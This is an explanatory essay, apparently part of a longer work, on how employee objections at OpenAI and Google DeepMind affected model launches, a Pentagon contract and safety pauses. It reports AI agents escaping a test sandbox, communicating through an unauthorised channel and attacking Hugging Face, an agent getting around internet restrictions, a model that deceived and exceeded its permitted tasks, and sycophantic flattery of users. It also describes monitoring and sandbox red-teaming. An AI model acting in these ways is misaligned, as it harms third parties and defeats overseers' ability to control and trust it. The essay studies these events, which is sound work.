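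The other evidence came from what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it launched because users in the trial had liked the model. A week later, it said the decision to launch was "the wrong call".

OpenAI and its employees differ on how clear the warning was. The company wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. Whoever approved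 the launch may then have seen an objection that was vaguer than the one the team was discussing, and so easier to overrule.

The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so good results on the offline evaluations were no reason to doubt the testers. The A/B tests measured whether users liked the model, and a model could do well on them by being sycophantic. Only the testers had been in a position to notice the problem, but their evidence was a few people's impressions against two favourable sets of data.

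That is easier to see in hindsight. A company that cancelled an update whenever an expert disliked its tone might release very few updates, and OpenAI has not published how often such impressions turn out to be right. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, nevertheless thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the test results over the vibe checks.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. Their complaints led the company to decide by Sunday to withdraw the update, which its own experts had failed to stop. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring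 an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

But OpenAI did not remove all the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements over earlier ones in maths, science and coding.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Before April 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked problems such as hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but mainly to measure progress. In the post-mortem, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also said it would block launches based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try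 a model first, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI changed its tests, and by November 2025 its safety review before each launch covered unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and conversations with users who might be delusional or manic. OpenAI also said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers found that later models were safer than GPT-4o.

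It is less clear that a bad result would stop a launch. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which did worse on both new tests than the version from 3 October. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the scores, each of which can be read as the share of replies that broke none of the company's rules.

| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version | GPT-5.1 Instant |
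|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

OpenAI called these slight regressions, although the share of unacceptable replies roughly doubled on the first test and almost quadrupled on the second. The tests use unusually difficult conversations, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. The new model was also still much better than the August version. Early trials with real users suggested a small improvement on mental health and a possible decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. It launched the model and said it would keep investigating.

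In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model was not connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not link the pressure or the goal to the decision on GPT-5.1.

OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on the company's mental health test also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68. OpenAI had named hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, but it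 released the update and published the results. The error rates were still lower than the August model's.

In one clear counterexample, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Researchers had flagged the behaviour, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that this did not make up for its faults.

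OpenAI has blocked a launch over a model's behaviour at least once. The 2025 promise may not have been the main reason, because by September the company was already under scrutiny over security breaches involving its models. Astra's faults also showed up in formal tests. None of these launches repeated the situation of April 2025, when the numbers looked good but the testers were uneasy, so the most demanding part of the promise has not been publicly tested. The promise also set no score below which OpenAI would refuse to launch, so the company could release GPT-5.1 Instant and the Luna update without clearly breaking the promise.

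Outsiders would struggle to check for themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds in long conversations, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

A model card is a public report on what a model can do, where it fails and how its developer tested it for safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for its most powerful models, and had made similar pledges at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still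 not published the report a week later, but did so afterwards.

No employee is known to have objected to this release. The delay matters because a model card is one of the few ways testers' findings reach people outside the company. Google's staff may have written a thorough assessment before the launch and shown it to everyone involved in the decision, but customers and independent researchers had to start using or studying the model without it. They could not have asked Google to reconsider a risk it had not yet described.

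### Who controlled the record

At Google, the reviewers' own manager could edit their assessment before it reached the people who approved the launch. At OpenAI, nobody is known to have altered the testers' comments, and the company wrote that it had weighed them before deciding. The OpenAI testers' concerns therefore seem to have received fuller consideration, though the testers had only an impression that something was wrong, while the Bard reviewers had a formal recommendation. Nearly 7,000 people read the internal note about Bard, by far the largest audience for any of these objections, but they had no say in the release.

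None of these objections stopped a launch, but they had more effect afterwards. OpenAI used its testers' comments to explain its mistake and rewrite its procedure. The comments may also matter in court. By early 2026 a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The plaintiffs could cite the testers' warning as evidence that OpenAI knew about sycophancy. It would be weaker evidence about any particular injury, because HH was available for only a few days and some of the users in trouble had begun their conversations weeks earlier.

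After Gennai removed the recommendation, the Google leaders who approved Bard could more easily have claimed that nobody had warned them. The objection hurt Google only when people familiar with it talked to reporters, and by then Bard was already public.

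## An appeal to executives: Google DeepMind and the Pentagon contract

The people who objected to Bard and to the ChatGPT update worked through ordinary launch reviews. In early 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, appealed to executives instead. Google was negotiating to supply Gemini, its main family of AI models, to the Pentagon for classified work, and Turner spent about two months trying to stop the deal or change its terms. Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, referred Turner's proposal to two senior policy staff. Google signed the deal before either of them replied.

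The decision was about a contract, not a model launch. Gemini was already on sale, and there was no disputed test result for Google DeepMind's safety councils to review. But like a tester who wants a launch postponed, Turner could not make the decision himself, and he had the same options for influencing it. He was worse off in one respect, because nobody had asked him to assess the contract. Even if he persuaded Google to propose terms, the Pentagon could reject them, and then the most he could hope for was that Google would walk away.

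Turner told the story in a long essay published on 15 July 2026 (Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*) and in a shorter article (Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). He is the only source for his private meetings and messages, including his exchange with Hassabis. Reporters have independently described the main employee letter and the terms of the contract.

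### The petition to Jeff Dean

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Critics objected that the law allows a great deal. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say that agencies can, for example, buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

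Turner expected Google to give in to similar pressure. On 26 February he posted in Google DeepMind's discussion channel, urging the company to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately about a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose such a deal. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

Turner chose Dean because he thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred research engineers resigned. Dean had joined when the company had about 30 employees, and he now co-led Gemini. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to listen if Dean told him he would leave over the contract. Several senior employees had indicated they would back Dean, but the plan did not depend on them, because Turner thought Pichai could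 break up a larger group by offering some of its members retention bonuses.

Turner's own resignation would have been a weak final step, so he was trying to borrow a stronger one.

Dean did publicly support Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in March by signing an amicus brief, a court submission by people who are not parties to the case. On 17 March Turner met him for lunch and suggested that Dean lead a new body to review government contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation.

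Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, since such a threat would have won at least some binding limits. The lack of binding limits is weak evidence for this, because Dean may have argued hard in private and lost, or Pichai may have decided that losing him was less dangerous than defying the Pentagon.

### The 25-page proposal

Turner had written the proposal on his days off, with advice from specialists in military and surveillance law. He later published a general version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The first part contained contract language that prohibited selecting targets without human control and profiling people indiscriminately, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

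The second part would set up a review body with seven seats, two of them for Google Cloud, the division that sells to governments. The chief scientist would choose the members. The members could delay a contract by up to ten days and would advise the chief scientist and Pichai in private. Pichai could overrule them, but the company would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI staff. To abolish the body, Google would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches.

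Turner was therefore asking for the authority to give advice and have it recorded, which is much less than a veto. His scheme resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's compliance group, whose director had to tell the regulator when management overruled it, but under Turner's scheme only colleagues would find out, and they might do so many months after Google had signed. The larger weakness was that the scheme depended entirely on the chief scientist. Turner trusted Dean, but Dean left within five months, and Google's management would have chosen his successor.

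Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but he thought Google could then have declined the contract and perhaps made it easier for other companies to decline theirs.

### An appeal with no deadline

After trying for a week to reach Hassabis through his managers, Turner messaged him directly on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. When he asked again a few days later, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the proposal but said he would not hear back for months.

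Turner went back to the senior staff. One asked him to keep them informed. He replied that there might be little time, since the Pentagon had given its suppliers until 8 July to accept the new terms. He said they could decide that Hassabis didn't need to see the proposal again, but he wanted them to make that decision. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply, and later that month Google signed.

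Turner writes in his essay that the proposal went unevaluated, which is slightly too strong, because the junior staff had at least looked at it. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason for the senior staff's silence. Contract negotiations are often confidential, so the senior staff may have been unable to discuss this one with a researcher who wasn't involved. They may also have read the proposal and thought it hopeless.

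Even so, an appeal can fail without anyone rejecting it. Hassabis passed a detailed document to specialists, as chief executives normally do, and they passed it to their own staff, who were friendly. Nobody gave Turner a refusal that he could answer or take to somebody more senior. The negotiators were working towards a date, but nobody had to reply to Turner by one, so the company could proceed without addressing his appeal.

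Nobody here had to defend a decision, as the executive in the worked example did. Turner had given his proposed review body a ten-day limit so that it could not obstruct the business, but management had no deadline for considering his objection.

A company could fix this by promising that, before it signs a contract, it will answer in writing any proposal about it that an executive has already referred for review. Turner's proposal would have qualified. The company could hardly promise this to every employee, because anyone could then delay a sale by sending in a long proposal.

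Senior managers had also told Turner throughout March that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought the leaders would sign, but it did not convince the managers. The managers may have believed what they said. But such reassurance gives other employees a reason to wait, and by the time it proves wrong, they can no longer object before the decision.

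### The signing and the wider letter

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The Washington Post saw a copy, and News India Times also ran its report as *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Many signatories worked at Google DeepMind. More than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). The signatories argued that Google would not be able to see or stop harmful uses on classified systems. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified work went too far.

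He says he learned of the deal at 11.45 p.m. the same day from a group on Signal, a messaging app, and that Google never announced it internally. A Google DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity gave a similar account to Nolan, who reported a week later that many staff still did not know about the contract. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by then, but it had become a request for Pichai to undo a decision that had already been made. On 1 May the Pentagon publicly named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

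The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that if Google's technical safeguards stopped the government from doing something lawful, the company would have to remove them. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of the contract's text.

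Turner also saw a risk from the AI itself. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expected the military to run Gemini on isolated servers where, by default, nobody with the right training would read that reasoning. He was guessing about a secret system, though isolation from outside networks is normal for classified work.

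### Google's defence

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. In October a spokesperson told the BBC that the company reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its AI principles. The spokesperson also said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that Google has strict rules against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

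Google also had a practical defence. Anthropic had just suffered for refusing, and the Pentagon would still have had advanced AI without Google, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Hassabis argued that companies like his needed to work with democratic governments, and he has said he wants a say when safety questions arise. Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal process can sometimes stop a deal.

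That process is less useful for a contract covering any lawful purpose, because reviewers cannot assess uses they don't know about. Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them (reported in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*). Hassabis had also said that Google's AI principles had not changed, although in February 2025 he co-wrote the announcement of a new version that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance.

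Turner does not accuse Google of punishing him. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who also resigned in October, told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. Google denied that employees lacked safe ways to speak up. Even when staff can raise concerns safely, they may not get an answer. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that before she left, Liguori had told Bloomberg that the company responded to staff concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders.

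### Who resigned, and why Jeff Dean left

Turner left on 9 June without another job. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned the same month and said Google's management had lost its moral compass. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee at OpenAI, had already resigned over her own company's Pentagon deal.

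*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped work the day after the news of the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She left about six months later, and also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military. All of Google's known protest resignations came after the company had signed. They could embarrass it or make it more cautious about the next contract, but it would have been easiest for Pichai to give way before the signing.

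Dean's departure is harder to interpret. On 5 August Google announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three prominent colleagues went with him. Pichai told staff that Dean wanted to try something new. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, his team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, was a founding investor in Discovery Loop and would supply it with computing power.

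Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) mentions employee protest, late models and the loss of other researchers as background to the changes, but does not give protest as Dean's reason for leaving. In a note added to his essay, Turner praised Dean for honouring his 2018 pledge, but accepted that no public information connected Dean's exit to the contract. Dean may have had private misgivings, but he left more than three months after the signing, with his employer's money and without a public complaint, so there is no good reason to count his exit as a protest resignation.

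### Why Project Maven ended differently

Google employees had won a similar dispute in 2018. Under Project Maven, Google supplied AI that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, attributed employees' weaker position in 2026 partly to layoffs and cost-cutting. This is plausible for ordinary engineers, but less so for leading AI researchers, whom Google's competitors were still hiring. Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. A threat to leave from researchers like them should have carried weight, but nobody is known to have made one over the contract.

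Her other explanation was that Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This fits the complaint that some staff had not heard of the April letter. Turner still collected 250 signatures in a day or two, but the closures may help explain why the total stayed near 1,000.

Fear of the Pentagon must have mattered too, given what had happened to Anthropic, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Google had already become less responsive before that dispute. TIME reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter against military contracts in 2024. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that they asked for a new governance body, among other things, and that Google took no decisive action.

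Google's removal of its weapons ban in 2025 is a weaker explanation than it first appears. It left employees without a rule to cite, but the Maven protesters had no such rule either, because Google wrote the ban in response to their protest.

The two cases also differ in timing. In 2018 Google let a contract lapse, which is easier than refusing one that a powerful customer is demanding or cancelling one just after signing it. A fairer comparison will be possible when the 2026 agreement is due for renewal.

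Maven did give the later objectors some influence. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the earlier contract, and that its employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to their doubts. Turner, who had recruited Dean and several of the other signatories, believes these doubts slowed the negotiations. But Google's executives may also have accepted looser limits than OpenAI's partly to show that they would not back out again.

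## Warnings and delays at OpenAI around the Hugging Face breach

Turner never got a decision from Google's senior policy staff, but OpenAI executives did answer two employees who warned them that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives said that the tests had to move quickly. A few months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test. In August and September, OpenAI held back two releases and twice stopped training models, which was almost certainly worse for the company than heeding the employees would have been.

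### The emails and the reply

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September; also run by DT Next) reports that two employees emailed top executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models while the company tested how capable they were. Monitoring means having software or people watch what a model does, so that somebody can step in if it goes wrong. The executives replied that the tests needed to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

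The reporters saw the emails, so their account of the exchange does not rely only on people's memories. But they did not date the emails precisely or name the executives who answered. They also did not quote the emails, so we don't know whether the employees asked for a particular measure, such as software that monitors every test, or only described the problem.

Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months. Some had asked about weaknesses in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The two said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time. According to employees, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. The next step up would have been Altman or the board's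 Safety and Security Committee, but Frenkel and colleagues do not report that the two employees went to either.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some AI development. He did not dispute the emails in the remarks that the newspaper printed. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.)

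Outsiders who reported flaws that summer also had trouble at first, but they got further than the two employees. Researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI that they could break into its systems. Stuckey told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, found a flaw that exposed users' private chats. OpenAI didn't act on his report until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, and then it fixed the flaw. The outsiders could demonstrate specific flaws, while the employees were warning that nobody would notice if something went wrong, which is harder to prove in advance.

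OpenAI's later account supports them on that point. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly large training runs and employees' use of new models. It had not monitored all the other work in which models used software tools. Two weeks later OpenAI added that tests it ran after the July attack indicated that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the test.

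In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) were being tested on their hacking skills when, without being told to, they broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

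### What OpenAI stopped, and who decided

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let jobs resume one at a time. Several of the larger delays that followed involved reinforcement learning, the kind of score-based training that had helped make ChatGPT sycophantic.

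| What OpenAI held back | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a new model, Astra, that did not meet new security requirements | 7 August | Gradual; Astra came out on 3 September |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the July attack; exact date not given | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Exact date not given | 28 August |
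| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 28 September | Not released by 18 November; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

On 1 September OpenAI was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it is unclear when those resumed.

The halt to Astra work is the only one of these delays that followed a published rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The company said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*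 (2026). Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

But OpenAI still had to judge whether to apply the requirement. It applies when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September. For more than three weeks before that, it treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the requirement. This cautious reading may have been easier to adopt so soon after an embarrassing breach. OpenAI did not mention any advice from the Safety Advisory Group in its announcements of 18 August and 1 September. Safety staff may have pressed for the cautious reading, or executives may have reached it themselves.

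The framework also left OpenAI to decide when the delay should end. On 1 September the company said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In one test, built after the July attack, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in 12, though OpenAI had other protections besides the model's refusals. A more cautious person could have waited on the same figures, but OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

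The two-week pause in reinforcement learning looks more like a choice by executives after public damage. OpenAI said it needed the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It gave the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It kept the largest run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He was describing a judgement and did not cite a threshold.

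OpenAI used "we" throughout its announcement of the pause and did not name who ordered it. Altman and Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, both defended the decision publicly. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there". Her team may have had considerable influence over which jobs restarted, even if it did not order the pause.

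The risk of losing staff may also have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had recently left, as had Joshua Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, all of whom had worked on safety or ethics. If Freedman is right, the risk of more departures worked much as the top step of an escalation ladder is supposed to. But he was judging from outside OpenAI, and Axios did not report that anyone had threatened to resign unless training stopped.

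The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI permanently ended that model's training, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further.

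OpenAI said its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption proved false, which gave the company a reason to stop regardless of how much harm the agent had done. But it was also under public pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI wrote that "we" had decided on the pause, which does not show whether safety staff made the decision, recommended it or heard about it afterwards.

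During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders could have believed for about three weeks that training was still paused.

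OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers flagged its deception and unauthorised actions, which is the best evidence that their concerns can stop a release there. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not specify a passing score in the statement printed in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it.

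Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused. The decision to pull it was therefore separate, although OpenAI announced it during the pause and the day before a White House meeting on AI. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business because, he said, the model would not have been good for users. Researchers may have won this argument on its merits, but after the summer's incidents any executive would also have found it awkward to overrule them.

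### The cost of a release and the cost of training

Altman's explanation also suggests why OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without losing much. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait. It hoped to keep training the same underlying model for use in later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Even if it had planned to launch GPT-6.1 on 1 October, it went without an upgraded Astra for less than seven weeks.

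It did give up the model's greater persistence at hard tasks, and Mowshowitz thought the decision left Anthropic, with its recent Opus 5.5, in a strong position. But the decision was a weak test of what happens when safety and commercial interests conflict.

Stopping training is more serious because it delays every later model that depends on the run and can leave expensive chips idle. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. The real cost may have been much lower, since OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

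Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products in August. OpenAI still described the cost of its new security standards as "great". Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed just to investigate the July attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Altman and Brockman later said that pausing training had hurt OpenAI competitively, and that OpenAI had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the two men proposed common safety standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind. Anthropic also delayed some training, for reasons it said were unrelated to any incident. An executive who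 believes that rivals will not wait has a strong reason to refuse a researcher's request for a training pause, even if he accepts her evidence.

OpenAI had also paused use of a model on internal evidence alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on a task for a long time. During a limited trial among employees, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. No customers were waiting for the model, so the delay did not threaten a launch date.

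The two employees who sent the emails had asked executives to worry about monitoring when release dates were at stake. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored. That expense may partly explain why executives had resisted, but OpenAI ended up paying it and accepting the delays as well.

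Outsiders could now see the damage, though the employees' argument was no stronger than before. OpenAI also had a more dangerous model, Astra, and a reasonable executive might have tightened security for that reason alone, so the attack does not explain everything. Still, because the later delays followed the attack, they are weak evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to act on a warning before anything went wrong.

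### Safety cases and the power to stop a run

On 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced, or frontier, models. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to put the practices into effect.

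Under the guidelines, a developer should not reward a model for cheating on its tasks, for example, and should penalise attempts to hack the test environment. It should also attack its own sandboxes (the isolated environments where models run) to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

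Who approves the documents matters most for safety staff. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, several senior managers would review a safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. These managers would include the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice president of research. The research managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account.

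That would give the head of safety a power that the *Preparedness Framework* gives no safety official. A tester who wanted to stop a run would need to convince only one of the reviewers. The performance reviews might also help her, because a research manager who expects to be held responsible for an accident has a self-interested reason to listen.

The veto would still belong to the head of safety, not her. It would be worth much less if the chief executive could override it or replace a head of safety who used it too often. It would also apply to training rather than release, so a head of safety who had approved a run could not use it later to block the release of the finished model.

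The two employees had warned about testing, and the July attack happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills. A rule that requires a safety case for reinforcement learning, read literally, would not have covered that test. The monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced in August would have covered it, because they also apply to evaluations.

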